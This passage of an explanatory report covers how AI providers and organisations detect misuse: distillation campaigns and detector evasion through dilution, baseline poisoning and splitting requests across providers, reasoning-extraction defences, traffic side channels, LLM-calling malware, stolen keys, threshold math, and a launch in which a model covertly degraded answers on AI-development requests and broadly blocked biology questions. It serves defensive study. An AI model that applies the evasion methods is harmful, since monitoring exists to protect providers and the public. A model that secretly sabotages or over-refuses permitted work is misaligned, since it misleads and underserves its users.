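| SEAT | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 97.9% | 100% |
| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 66.3% | 77.8% |

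Mahalanobis distance catches more of the most diluted attacks than MMD does, but its false alarms would make it hard to use. Suppose one window in 1,000 contains an attack that makes up 10% of its requests. In 10,000 windows, MMD would produce about nine correct flags and 30 false ones, while Mahalanobis distance would produce about eight correct and more than 1,400 false.

Dilution weakens MMD faster than one might expect. If a share ρ of the window comes from the attacker and the rest is normal, then on average

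MMD² of the mixed window = ρ² × MMD² of pure attack traffic

If pure attack traffic has an MMD² of 0.30, a window with 10% attack requests scores 0.003 and one with 5% scores 0.00075. Halving the attacker's share therefore cuts the score to a quarter. Random variation in MMD² is roughly inversely proportional to window size, so detecting the smaller share takes a window about four times as large. In further tests on five of the pairs, detection at 5% attack requests rose from 1.2% with windows of 100 requests to 74.4% with windows of 1,500. Lowering the threshold to the 90th percentile increased detection to 83.6%, but also increased false positives from 0% to 1.6%.

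Liu and colleagues also found, on one pair, that attack requests chosen to resemble normal traffic were somewhat harder to detect when heavily diluted, but they produced a much less accurate copied model.

The tests show that MMD can detect a change in traffic. But the 0.3% false-positive rate was measured on harmless windows from the same datasets as the baseline, so it doesn't show how well MMD separates attacks from harmless changes, such as the arrival of a new kind of customer. Account details such as shared payment cards could help distinguish the two, but the detector does not use them.

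### When misuse becomes part of the baseline

MMD also depends on a clean record of normal use. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding attack requests to the reference pool and recalculating the threshold:

| Attack requests in the baseline | Harmless windows flagged | Flagged at 5% attack requests | Flagged at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
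| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

The dilution formula explains these numbers. If the baseline contains a share *c* of the same attack traffic, ρ² becomes (ρ − *c*)², so only the difference between the window's share and the baseline's matters. With 5% in the baseline, a clean window is as far from the baseline as a window with 10% attack requests, and the detector flags the two about equally often. A window with exactly 5% matches the baseline and nearly always passes.

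A baseline can treat misuse as normal if an attack is already under way when the provider builds it, or if the misuse grows slowly afterwards. Suppose a detector flags any account whose monthly volume is more than 10% above the previous month's. An account that grows by 5% a month never triggers it, yet its volume more than triples in two years. Comparing current volume with a baseline from two years ago would reveal the growth, but it would also flag honest customers whose businesses had grown.

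Liu and colleagues recommend starting from trusted traffic, controlling what enters the baseline later, and regularly rechecking the threshold on recent harmless requests. A provider could also keep an old baseline and have staff investigate accounts that deviate from it but not from the current one. Someone must still decide which recent traffic is harmless enough to use, and an undiscovered campaign would look harmless.

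### Distillation campaigns

AI companies often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but they object when competitors distil those models without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

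That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, but the accounts stood out as a group. Anthropic says the volume, structure and focus of the prompts differed from normal use, and that the accounts it linked to DeepSeek had identical patterns, coordinated timing and shared payment methods. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

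Anthropic used different evidence to identify the companies behind the accounts. It compared IP addresses, request metadata and details of the computer systems involved, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. These known indicators are much like signatures, and they can identify a small campaign that doesn't look unusual. Anthropic does not say how many of the 24,000 accounts it first noticed through behaviour and how many through indicators, so readers can't tell from the report which method finds more.

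The two methods work well in sequence. Unusual behaviour leads investigators to a group of accounts, whose addresses and payment details then become signatures for finding others. But the signatures don't last long. Just Security reports that new accounts replaced the banned ones within hours. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers, the kind of dilution that Liu and colleagues tested.

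Other providers have reported similar activity. According to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, Google described a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini models. Anthropic also said in a September 2026 threat report that overseas laboratories had used distillation extensively to keep pace with American ones. For example, it said that Zhipu, a Chinese company also known as Z.AI, had copied cybersecurity capabilities from leading US models.

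OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an attempt to obtain its models' protected reasoning, the working notes that a model writes before its final answer. *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI first saw a low level of activity on 1 July, then 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the same extraction pattern on 24 and 25 July. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation, there were 15,000 suspicious users.

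That is about four prompts per user over the two busiest days, so a limit on each account's volume would not have helped. But the prompts had a common purpose that OpenAI could recognise, which makes this another case of detection by behaviour. OpenAI cited no technical evidence for the claim that people working for Moonshot AI were behind a core group of the accounts, and it said it was unclear whether all the activity was related. The number of prompts also doesn't show how many attempts succeeded.

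In their advisory, published the same month, the US agencies say that six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) took billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies recommend that providers look for unusual accounts and behaviour, and compare what they find with other providers, cloud platforms and resellers. They also suggest subtly altering responses to suspected distillers to make the data less valuable. Unlike blocking, this risks giving wrongly suspected customers worse answers without their knowledge.

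China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the allegations on 9 September, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The ministry said they lacked a factual and legal basis and called distillation a neutral and widely used technique. Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence because the providers keep the account data private. It is easier to believe that the activity was coordinated than to believe the attribution, since a provider can see thousands of accounts sending similar prompts but has to infer who is paying for them.

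### How much of the reduction came from detection

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, explains that the figure refers to reasoning tokens, of which distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer than before, and links the drop to safeguards that restrict access to Claude's reasoning. The figure does not mean that Anthropic detects 90 to 99% of distillers.

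许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, that Anthropic used several measures together. It restricted access to the reasoning, added a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract it, and set tighter limits on accounts that kept trying. It also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt. 许 doesn't report how much each measure contributed to the reduction, so the share due to restricted access is unknown.

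The main restriction works without detecting anyone. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, explains that Claude's reasoning is sent back and forth encrypted during a conversation. The system now checks that each piece of reasoning returns with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If they have changed, the system reports an error or, if the developer has chosen this, continues without the reasoning. On some models, only the account that created a piece of reasoning, or an account linked to it, can use it, so a distiller's stored conversations are less useful after a ban.

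The check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. On four slightly older models it covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most distillation among new accounts. Honest developers may need to change programs that shorten or edit earlier messages. Anthropic also charges for requests that its more accurate filters block, which discourages repeated attempts but occasionally means an innocent customer pays for a blocked request. Anthropic says the classifier's false-positive rate is below 0.1%.

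Tests by both companies suggest that hiding the reasoning is worthwhile. According to 许, a model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on a programming benchmark, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026) describes a similar OpenAI experiment, in which full reasoning raised the score on a test of exploiting software weaknesses from 26.2% to 36.0%. But when the trained models had little compute for each problem, the one trained on summaries did better.

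Restriction also has limits. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) conclude that a defence is probably ineffective if responses still contain enough information to roughly reconstruct the reasoning. They suggest that judging requests in batches could work better. Paying customers have to see final answers, so a provider still needs some way to recognise customers who collect them on a large scale.

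日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI checks individual requests and responses for attempts to extract reasoning, and separately looks for connections between accounts so that it can ban whole networks. It bans between several thousand and tens of thousands of accounts a week. OpenAI's document does not give the share of legitimate requests that its defences wrongly block. If even 1% of 10,000 weekly bans were mistakes, 100 innocent customers would lose their accounts every week.

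### Activity spread over several providers

The agencies say that Chinese companies deliberately divide their requests among providers and reach the same models through cloud platforms and resellers. In the earlier example, a campaign of 2,500 requests was 5 standard errors from normal. If the campaign splits those requests equally among four providers, each receives 625, and the campaign is only 2.5 standard errors from normal at each one. With a threshold of 3 standard errors, each provider would detect the campaign only about 31% of the time, compared with 98% if one provider received all the requests.

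The providers could recover the full distance without exchanging any customer's text. If each calculates its own distance and the errors are independent, the combined distance is

(2.5 + 2.5 + 2.5 + 2.5) ÷ √4 = 5

They would first have to know that the four sets of accounts belong to the same campaign. Establishing that requires shared indicators, such as payment details or internet addresses, which can be personal data. A mistaken link could also get an innocent customer banned by several companies at once. Anthropic and OpenAI say they share technical indicators with other AI companies, and OpenAI gave information about the July activity to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

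### Keeping records

A detector can only group requests that the provider still has on record. If an account in the earlier example sends 20 requests a day, it takes 125 days to send 2,500. A provider that deletes its records after 30 days, the period Anthropic chose for Claude Fable 5, never has more than 600 of the account's requests to analyse, which gives a distance of about 2.4 standard errors instead of 5.

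Some of this analysis doesn't require keeping the text. To calculate an average score, a provider needs only the number of requests and the sum of their scores, which it can keep for years. Analyzing volume, timing and shared payment details doesn't require text either. But totals help only with questions the provider thought of before discarding the text. When investigators discover a new template, they need the text of old requests to find out who used it before.

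Embeddings are not anonymous. John Morris and colleagues showed in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) that a program could recover 92% of short texts exactly from their embeddings. The average of thousands of embeddings reveals much less about any one request but still shows roughly what a customer works on.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Some businesses have "zero retention" agreements, under which the provider does not store their conversations. These agreements protect confidential material but prevent the provider from noticing misuse that develops over many requests. Anthropic is trying to solve this problem with its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public beta in November 2026, according to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026).

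The logs stay in the customer's own cloud, and the customer's staff receive any flags. A hospital could therefore learn that someone was using a stolen access key to build malware in small steps, without giving Anthropic a permanent copy of its patients' information.

This arrangement is better suited to finding a rogue employee or an intruder than to finding a dishonest customer. If a company set up an account to distil Claude, its own staff would receive the warnings. Keeping each customer's logs separate also makes it harder to find a campaign spread over many customers, unless Anthropic can compare some information across them. The account details it needs for billing would allow part of that comparison, but not a search for shared templates.

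The argument for keeping records despite the privacy concerns is that some serious misuse is almost impossible to detect without them, and the interests of its victims also matter. Anthropic, for instance, found the API customer responsible for the child-abuse violations by searching Claude's self-assessments. Short retention periods, limited staff access and automated analysis can reduce the intrusion on other users' privacy.

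The argument against storing conversations is that almost all of them belong to people who have done nothing wrong, and that a provider cannot fully control what happens to data once it exists. Hackers may steal it, or a court may demand it, so a promise to delete data after 30 days is weaker protection than never storing it. In May 2025, a federal court hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted themselves. The order did not affect business customers with zero-retention agreements, because OpenAI had no stored conversations of theirs to preserve.

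Storing logs in the customer's cloud partly answers this objection, because a break-in at Anthropic would not expose every customer's logs. It protects the customer's employees less, because their employer holds the logs and its staff review the flags. An employee who asks Claude about an illness or a dispute with a manager may have more reason to worry about a colleague reading the conversation than about Anthropic. A business could reduce that risk by letting reviewers open only flagged conversations and recording each time they open one.

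## Monitoring calls to AI services from an organisation's own network

An organisation has two main reasons to monitor the calls its computers make to AI services. An intruder may have planted a program that uses these services, or somebody may have stolen one of the organisation's access keys.

### What encryption leaves visible

Programs normally call AI services over TLS, the encryption that also protects ordinary web browsing. Someone watching the network can't read the request or the response. They can usually see the name of the server, such as api.openai.com, but not the rest of the web address. They can also see when each message passes and how long it is, because TLS adds only a small fixed amount to the length:

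encrypted size = original size + constant

Network traffic doesn't show which program called an AI service, but security software on the computer can record this. Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025), a report on a piece of malware, includes a search that counts each program's connections to OpenAI's server and the devices and days involved. These counts can help analysts distinguish a web browser that connects from 400 devices, which is unremarkable, from a printer utility that connects from one device every day for a month, which needs investigating whatever its messages contain.

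### Guessing the topic from packet sizes

Streaming a response reveals more than sending it as a single large message. If a service sends each token in its own packet, the packet sizes reveal the lengths of the tokens. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether such information is enough to identify the topic of a conversation. They took 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each version 100 times to 28 models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations using only the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets.

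For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier would find 20% of the conversations about money laundering with 100% precision. This is a projection for traffic with 10,000 other conversations for every one about money laundering.

That precision is much less certain than it sounds. For several models it drops to 10.5% when the classifier has to find half of the target conversations, which is exactly the precision that one false alarm among 2,343 unrelated questions would produce. The test therefore seems to have used about a fifth of the unrelated questions. A true false-alarm rate of about 0.13%, or 13 in 10,000, could still produce no false alarms among 2,343 questions, and at that rate precision would be below 2%. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading the projections conservatively, though they also expect more training data to improve the classifiers.

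Providers can disguise the pattern by adding random padding to each packet, sending several tokens together, or inserting fake packets, but none of these methods removed the leak completely. On GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect, each lowered the classifier's overall score from about 98% to between 93% and 95%. Sending five tokens at a time worked much better for most of the other models tested. By November 2025, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI had introduced fixes, while some other providers had declined to do so or had not replied. All the measurements predate the fixes.

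An employer could use the same technique to look for misuse without decrypting traffic, but a guess about the topic is a poor reason to accuse someone. The privacy risk is more serious, because an internet provider, a government or a stranger on the same café Wi-Fi could try to find out who is asking about an illness or a banned political movement.

### Gateways

An organisation that needs to read the text can send all its AI traffic through a gateway. Applications connect to the gateway instead of the provider. The gateway decrypts each request, checks who sent it, records it and forwards it over a new encrypted connection. It uses its own copy of the provider key, so the applications don't need one. The response returns by the same route.

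*Splunking the LLM Gateways. Search Head Meets Prompt Head*, Soto's post for the log-analysis company Splunk, lists what a gateway can record: the user, application, model, prompt, response, number of tokens, cost, failed requests and any software tools the model called. If the gateway records prompts and responses, the organisation can check them with NOVA rules or its own guard model. It can also look for use outside working hours or calls to a model that an application doesn't normally use.

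A gateway can monitor only the traffic that passes through it, so the organisation also has to block direct connections to AI providers. Any program that still attempts one is then easy to detect.

The drawback is that one machine holds the API keys for every provider and a record of everyone's prompts. Microsoft (2026) reported an attack on a gateway running LiteLLM, a popular open-source program. SecurityWeek's *LLMs in Attacker Crosshairs, Warns Threat Intel Firm* describes attackers searching the internet for misconfigured proxy servers that would give them access to AI models.

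SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026) reports that in June 2026 intruders used a company's LiteLLM gateway to mine cryptocurrency. The mining traffic was encrypted and used the same port as ordinary web traffic. The security company Darktrace noticed it because of its destination, the number of connections and the lack of similar traffic elsewhere on the network. The intruders' aim was unrelated to AI, but the machine they controlled also had access to the company's models on Amazon Bedrock.

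### Malware that calls a language model

A conventional file signature matches harmful code inside a program. Malware that calls a language model may contain very little harmful code, because it sends the model a description of a task and runs the code the model writes. That code can differ each time, so a signature based on one infection may not match the next. But the program still has to store its instructions to the model, and usually an API key, because most commercial services reject requests without one.

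Researchers at SentinelLABS, part of the security company SentinelOne, used this to search for such malware. As Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro explain in *LABScon25 Replay*, they examined a year of files on VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files for scanning. They searched in two ways:

- **Keys.** Each provider's keys have a recognisable format. OpenAI's, for example, contain a fixed string that encodes the company's name. YARA rules for these formats found more than 7,000 files with over 6,000 different keys.
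- **Prompts.** The researchers also searched programs for text structured like a prompt, then used a small language model to judge whether its purpose was malicious.

Most of the 7,000 files were harmless programs whose developers had left a key inside by mistake, according to Paganini (2025), in *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*. A key is therefore weak evidence of malware, and the prompt is much better evidence of a program's purpose. Together the searches uncovered MalTerminal, which uses GPT-4 to write either ransomware or a program that gives an attacker remote control. It relied on an OpenAI interface that had since been retired, which suggests that it was an early example. The researchers found no sign that anyone had used it in an attack.

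A stored key is also a weakness for the attacker, because the malware loses access to the model if the provider cancels the key. In *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, Fishbein describes another search of VirusTotal, which found 647 different keys, mostly in Android apps. About 99.5% no longer worked. Fishbein suspects that providers scan VirusTotal for their own keys and cancel them, although many of the files were old enough for the keys to have expired or been replaced.

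Searching for keys doesn't find every kind of model-calling malware. Fishbein lists five examples:

| Malware | Where it gets a model | Key stored in the malware |
|---|---|---|
| MalTerminal | OpenAI | Yes |
| PromptFlux | Google | Yes |
| LameHug | Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models | None observed |
| PromptLock (a research prototype) | A model running on the infected computer | None needed |
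| QuietVault | AI tools the victim has already installed | None needed |

Network monitoring also has gaps. PromptLock makes no calls to an outside AI service, and QuietVault's calls would come from a tool the victim already uses. All five must still send a model instructions, so searching for stored prompts could cover more of them than searching for keys.

Malware that calls a model while running still seems to be a minority of AI-related malware. Arctic Wolf, a security company, collected 22,331 files that matched its rules for AI-related malware between February 2025 and February 2026. About 8% contained code for calling a model while running, and about 7% contained a key. Signature-based antivirus programs had missed 39% of the collection when the company gathered it. Most of those files were malware that a model had helped to write, so the 39% figure is weak evidence of how often these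 programs miss malware that calls a model.

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) found only 12 of 405 AI-related samples on computers protected by Palo Alto Networks, Unit 42's parent company. Ordinary methods, such as monitoring what a program does as it runs, detected all 12. But the records from those computers end in June 2025, and a search for exact files would miss altered copies. The 12 samples included ransomware partly written with a language model and a fake recipe app, but Unit 42 describes none of them as calling a model. These findings support the claim that AI-written malware behaves like other malware more than the claim that model-calling malware is rare today.

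### Malware hidden in AI traffic

Some malware imitates AI traffic or uses an AI service even though it doesn't need a model. Malware often has to contact its operator for instructions, and in a company where hundreds of programs call AI services, one more call may not attract attention.

Akamai, which runs a large network for delivering and protecting websites, found a program that gave its operator full remote control of the victim's computer. The program sent its messages to an address ending in "/v1/chat/completions", which OpenAI introduced for chat requests and many other providers have copied. But the server was run by the attacker on a Chinese cloud service.

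A signature detected the file, which already matched several YARA rules and was marked as malicious on VirusTotal. The format of its messages then showed that they were only disguised as chat requests. A normal chat request includes a key, a model name and a list of messages, but this program sent only a single block of encoded text. To check how unusual that was, Akamai looked at 151 addresses of the same type among its customers. Some used slightly different field names, but all the conversations broadly followed the usual format.

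An organisation can check a request's format only where it can read the request, such as at a gateway, because TLS hides the URL path and the message. Without decryption, it could still notice that the server didn't belong to any AI provider it used.

Neither check would have helped much with SesameOp, which Microsoft discovered in July 2025 while investigating a break-in that had gone unnoticed for months. SesameOp contacted the real OpenAI service and used it as a mailbox:

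1. The attacker left an encrypted command in an OpenAI account.
2. The malware collected the command, decrypted it and ran it on the victim's computer.
3. It encrypted the result and posted it to the same account for the attacker to read.

The SesameOp malware sent its requests to a genuine destination through a normal OpenAI interface. It never asked a model to write anything, so a classifier that looked for harmful prompts and responses would have had nothing useful to assess. Investigators noticed that Microsoft's own programming tools were loading unfamiliar software libraries on the infected computers. They searched for other tools doing the same, and SesameOp was among the files they found.

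The malware contained the attacker's OpenAI key. Microsoft passed the key to OpenAI, which used it as a signature to identify the attacker's account, then disabled both the key and the account. A strict gateway might have stopped the malware earlier, because the key didn't belong to the victim. Tracking which programs contacted OpenAI might also have stopped it earlier, if somebody had investigated the unfamiliar ones.

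### Stolen keys

In May 2024 the security company Sysdig described an attack it called "LLMjacking", in which thieves used stolen cloud credentials to reach ten AI services, intending to sell the access while the account's owner paid. Red Sky Alliance cites estimates that a victim could lose over $46,000 a day with Claude 2-generation models, and more than $100,000 a day with Claude 3 Opus.

Thieves also act quickly. For Entro's *LLMjacking in the Wild*, researchers published working Amazon cloud keys. Thieves first tried to misuse a key after 17 minutes on average, and after nine minutes in the fastest case.

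Someone using a stolen key normally calls the service from another computer, so the victim's own network may show no sign of the misuse. The evidence is in the account's logs at the cloud provider, but a single call with a stolen key looks like any other valid call there. The account also has a real customer's history of legitimate use, unlike the fraudulent accounts used for distillation. Detection therefore depends on comparing the call with the key owner's normal use.

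Security companies publish rules for this:

- Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* (2026) flags a long-term key that lists the available models and then calls one within 15 minutes. An established application already knows which model it uses, and most use temporary credentials. A developer trying the service for the first time can set off the same alarm.
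- Datadog's *Amazon Bedrock activity InvokeModel multiple regions* looks for a long-term key that calls models in several of Amazon's geographical regions.
- Wiz's *New Developments in LLM Hijacking Activity* combines both types of detection. One rule looks for an unusual account making repeated calls to models. Another is a signature, which matches a set of permissions named "New_Policy" that thieves created in a known campaign.

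A new location is another common warning sign, though it may only mean that an employee is travelling. Several weak signs together are more convincing. SiliconANGLE reports that the day after the cryptomining alert, Darktrace flagged a different user at the same company. Most of this user's earlier activity had come from Amazon's addresses, but now a request came from Vietnam to check how much email the account could send, which the user had not done for at least three months. The same key was then used in failed attempts to list and call AI models, and somebody tried to create a new user. Darktrace found no evidence that the two incidents were connected.

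A sudden rise in spending is the easiest sign of misuse to understand. A thief spending $46,000 a day spends about $32 a minute and would pass a daily limit of $320 in ten minutes. Bills can take hours to update, so an alert based on token counts is faster.

### Why agents make normal use hard to define

Spending and volume limits work best when use is steady. Automated agents make use much less steady, because one instruction from a person can lead to hundreds of calls, at any hour. Elastic's *Potential Abuse of Resources by High Token Count and Large Response Sizes* lists authorised heavy use as a likely cause of false alarms.

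Suppose an employee's account makes 50 calls on nine days out of ten and 2,050 on the tenth, when an agent runs a large job. The average is 250 calls a day and the standard deviation is 600, so an alert set three standard deviations above the average would go off only above 2,050 calls. On an ordinary day, a thief using the account could make 2,000 calls, 40 times the employee's own use, without triggering it. A fixed limit of 500 calls, as in Elastic's *AWS Bedrock High-Frequency Single-Model Inference API Probing*, would catch the thief if the organisation applied it daily, but would also raise a false alarm whenever the agent ran a large job.

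Separate keys for people and agents solve part of this problem, because each key then has a narrower baseline. An agent's call volume may still vary enormously, but it usually runs on the same server and calls the same few models. If the organisation uses a gateway, its provider keys should be used only from the gateway's address. A single call from any other address is a reason to replace the key, however little the call costs.

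## False alarms, missed misuse and where to set the threshold

Every detector, like the daily limit on calls, involves a choice between false alarms and missed misuse, and the choice gets harder as misuse gets rarer.

### Why rare misuse brings so many false alarms

Suppose a detector checks *N* exchanges. If *b* is the base rate, *bN* of them are harmful and (1 − *b*)*N* are harmless. With a detection rate of *d* and a false-positive rate of *f*, the detector flags *d* × *bN* harmful exchanges and *f* × (1 − *b*)*N* harmless ones. Precision is the number of correct flags divided by all flags, and *N* cancels out:

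precision = *bd* ÷ (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

When the share of exchanges that are misuse, *b*, is small, 1 − *b* is almost 1. Half the flags are then correct only if the false-positive rate, *f*, is about as small as *bd*, where *d* is the share of misuse the detector catches. If one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, even a detector that catches everything needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for half its flags to be correct.

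Axelsson (2000) used this formula in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* to argue that false alarms limit an intrusion detector more than missed attacks do. The fallacy is to ignore the base rate. If a medical test is right 99% of the time and one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

Axelsson imagined a small computer network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. The base rate is 20 in a million. A detector that caught every intrusion, with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, would have a precision of 66%. If it caught 70% of intrusions, precision would fall only to 58%. But if its false-positive rate rose to 1 in 1,000, precision would drop to about 2%, even with perfect detection.

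Low precision matters because people stop paying attention to the alarms. Axelsson cited studies suggesting that most operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants would lose faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time. Nobody had yet run such experiments in computer security. In the test results Axelsson collected, the anomaly detectors had false-positive rates at least ten times too high for the imagined network. The best signature-based detectors came close to the requirement, but signature-based detectors were far worse at catching attacks that were new to them.

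### Three detectors and a cascade

In this invented example, a provider handles 10 million exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful. Its signatures catch 30% of the harmful exchanges, with one false alarm per million harmless ones. Its anomaly detector catches 80% at a false-positive rate of 1%, and its classifier catches 90% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The provider can also run the last two as a cascade, in which the classifier checks only the exchanges that the anomaly detector has flagged.

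| Detector | Harmful exchanges flagged | Harmful exchanges missed | Harmless exchanges flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 30 | 70 | 10 | 75% |
| Anomaly detector | 80 | 20 | 100,000 | 0.08% |
| Classifier | 90 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Anomaly detector, then classifier | 72 | 28 | 100 | 42% |

At two minutes per flag, one person could review the signature matches in 80 minutes and the cascade's flags in less than six hours. Reviewing the anomaly detector's flags would take more than 400 people a full working day.

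The figures for the cascade assume that the two detectors make independent errors, so that the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of the anomaly detector's false alarms, the same rate as for harmless traffic in general. This is optimistic, because both may wrongly flag a harmless exchange in a rare language or about obscure software. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of those false alarms instead, 1,000 would remain and precision would be about 7%. In the worst case, the anomaly detector would also flag all 10,000 of the classifier's false alarms. Precision would then be below 1%, and the anomaly detector would have saved computation without removing any false alarms.

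Dependence has much less effect on the number of harmful exchanges caught. The anomaly detector flags 80 of the 100, and the classifier would miss only 10 if it saw all 100, so the cascade catches between 70 and 80.

The provider can count false alarms by reviewing flags, but it has no similar way to count misses. The cascade leaves 28 harmful exchanges among nearly 10 million unflagged ones, so someone who read 10,000 unflagged exchanges at random would have less than a 3% chance of finding one that was harmful. Published detection rates therefore usually come from test sets and hired attackers, which may not resemble real misuse.

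### How costs determine the threshold

The best threshold depends on how much damage each kind of mistake does. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, *M* the cost of a miss, and *p* the probability that a particular exchange is harmful, given its score. Blocking the exchange costs (1 − *p*)*F* on average, and allowing it costs *pM*. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of damage. If a missed spam message does 4 units, the provider should block only when the probability of misuse exceeds 20%. If missed malware does 1,000, the threshold drops to about 0.1%. If serious help with a biological weapon does 10 million, the threshold is about 1 in 10 million. Few classifiers could show that a virology question is below that threshold, so the provider would block nearly all such questions.

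The harm from a false alarm depends on the action the flag triggers. A fallback disrupts the user less than a refusal, so it justifies a lower threshold. Closing an account harms an innocent customer far more, so a score that justifies a fallback may be much too low for a ban.

The estimated harm from a miss should include only what the model adds. If a search engine or a weaker model would give the same help, blocking the request prevents little harm. This added harm is the hardest part of the calculation to estimate, because nobody can measure the harm from a catastrophe that hasn't happened, and a large enough guess would justify blocking almost anything.

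### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with deliberately broad filters. It used the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which had some of the safeguards lifted and was available only to a small group of vetted partners. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that classifiers would send Fable 5 requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The company said it would tell users each time this happened, and that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

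A rate per session can make a filter look more intrusive than it is for any one request. If each request in a 20-request session has an independent 0.26% chance of a fallback, about 5% of sessions will have at least one. An average also hides large differences between users. Fable 5 fell back on most requests related to biology and chemistry, so a microbiologist would have seen fallbacks constantly, while a novelist might never see one.

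Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow selection of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic said it decided to block more because well-resourced attackers might want help with risky research and because models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models were better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, although Anthropic had not trained its models for the task. The virus is a harmless type used in gene therapy, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous one.

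Anthropic later explained that refining the biology classifier before release would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Starting with a near-total block let people in other fields use the model in the meantime. The company knew the block would frustrate legitimate biologists but accepted this because a single failure could be catastrophic. In terms of the threshold formula, it treated *M* as very large and used fallback to keep *F* down.

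### Hidden limits on building AI models

The launch announcement left out a fourth restriction. The original version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its safety report on the two models, described limits on requests about developing frontier language models, such as how to build large-scale training systems or design AI chips. The system would make Fable 5 less effective on these requests, for example by altering the prompt or steering the model's internal activations. It would not switch to another model or notify users.

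Anthropic was concerned that Fable 5 could help other developers build equally risky models without equally good safeguards. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the company's estimate that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Many AI researchers objected. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use visible filters for biology and cybersecurity, even sensitive ones. But Lambert complained that the company was misleading its users, and that a measure presented as safety looked more like a way to protect its commercial lead. Lambert asked why Anthropic had not simply used a classifier and a fallback, as it did elsewhere.

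Hidden limits also make each false alarm more harmful. A researcher who gets a poor result can't tell whether the idea was bad or the system had weakened the model, and may abandon good work. Users also can't report mistakes they don't know about, so Anthropic would have lost much of the feedback it needs to correct them.

Anthropic reversed the policy on 11 June, two days after the launch. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and that takes time to get right. A hidden safeguard can be targeted more narrowly, which had let the company release the model quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic called its choice to hide the safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Requests flagged under this policy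 would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and API users would receive a reason for the refusal.

A filter that attackers can probe needs some margin for error, so it will probably flag more harmless requests. But a small number of hidden false alarms can do more damage than a larger number of visible ones, because they give all users in the field reason to doubt the answers they get, including the great majority whose requests the system never touched. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely. Lambert praised the speed of the reversal but said it did not fully restore trust.

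### The safety margin

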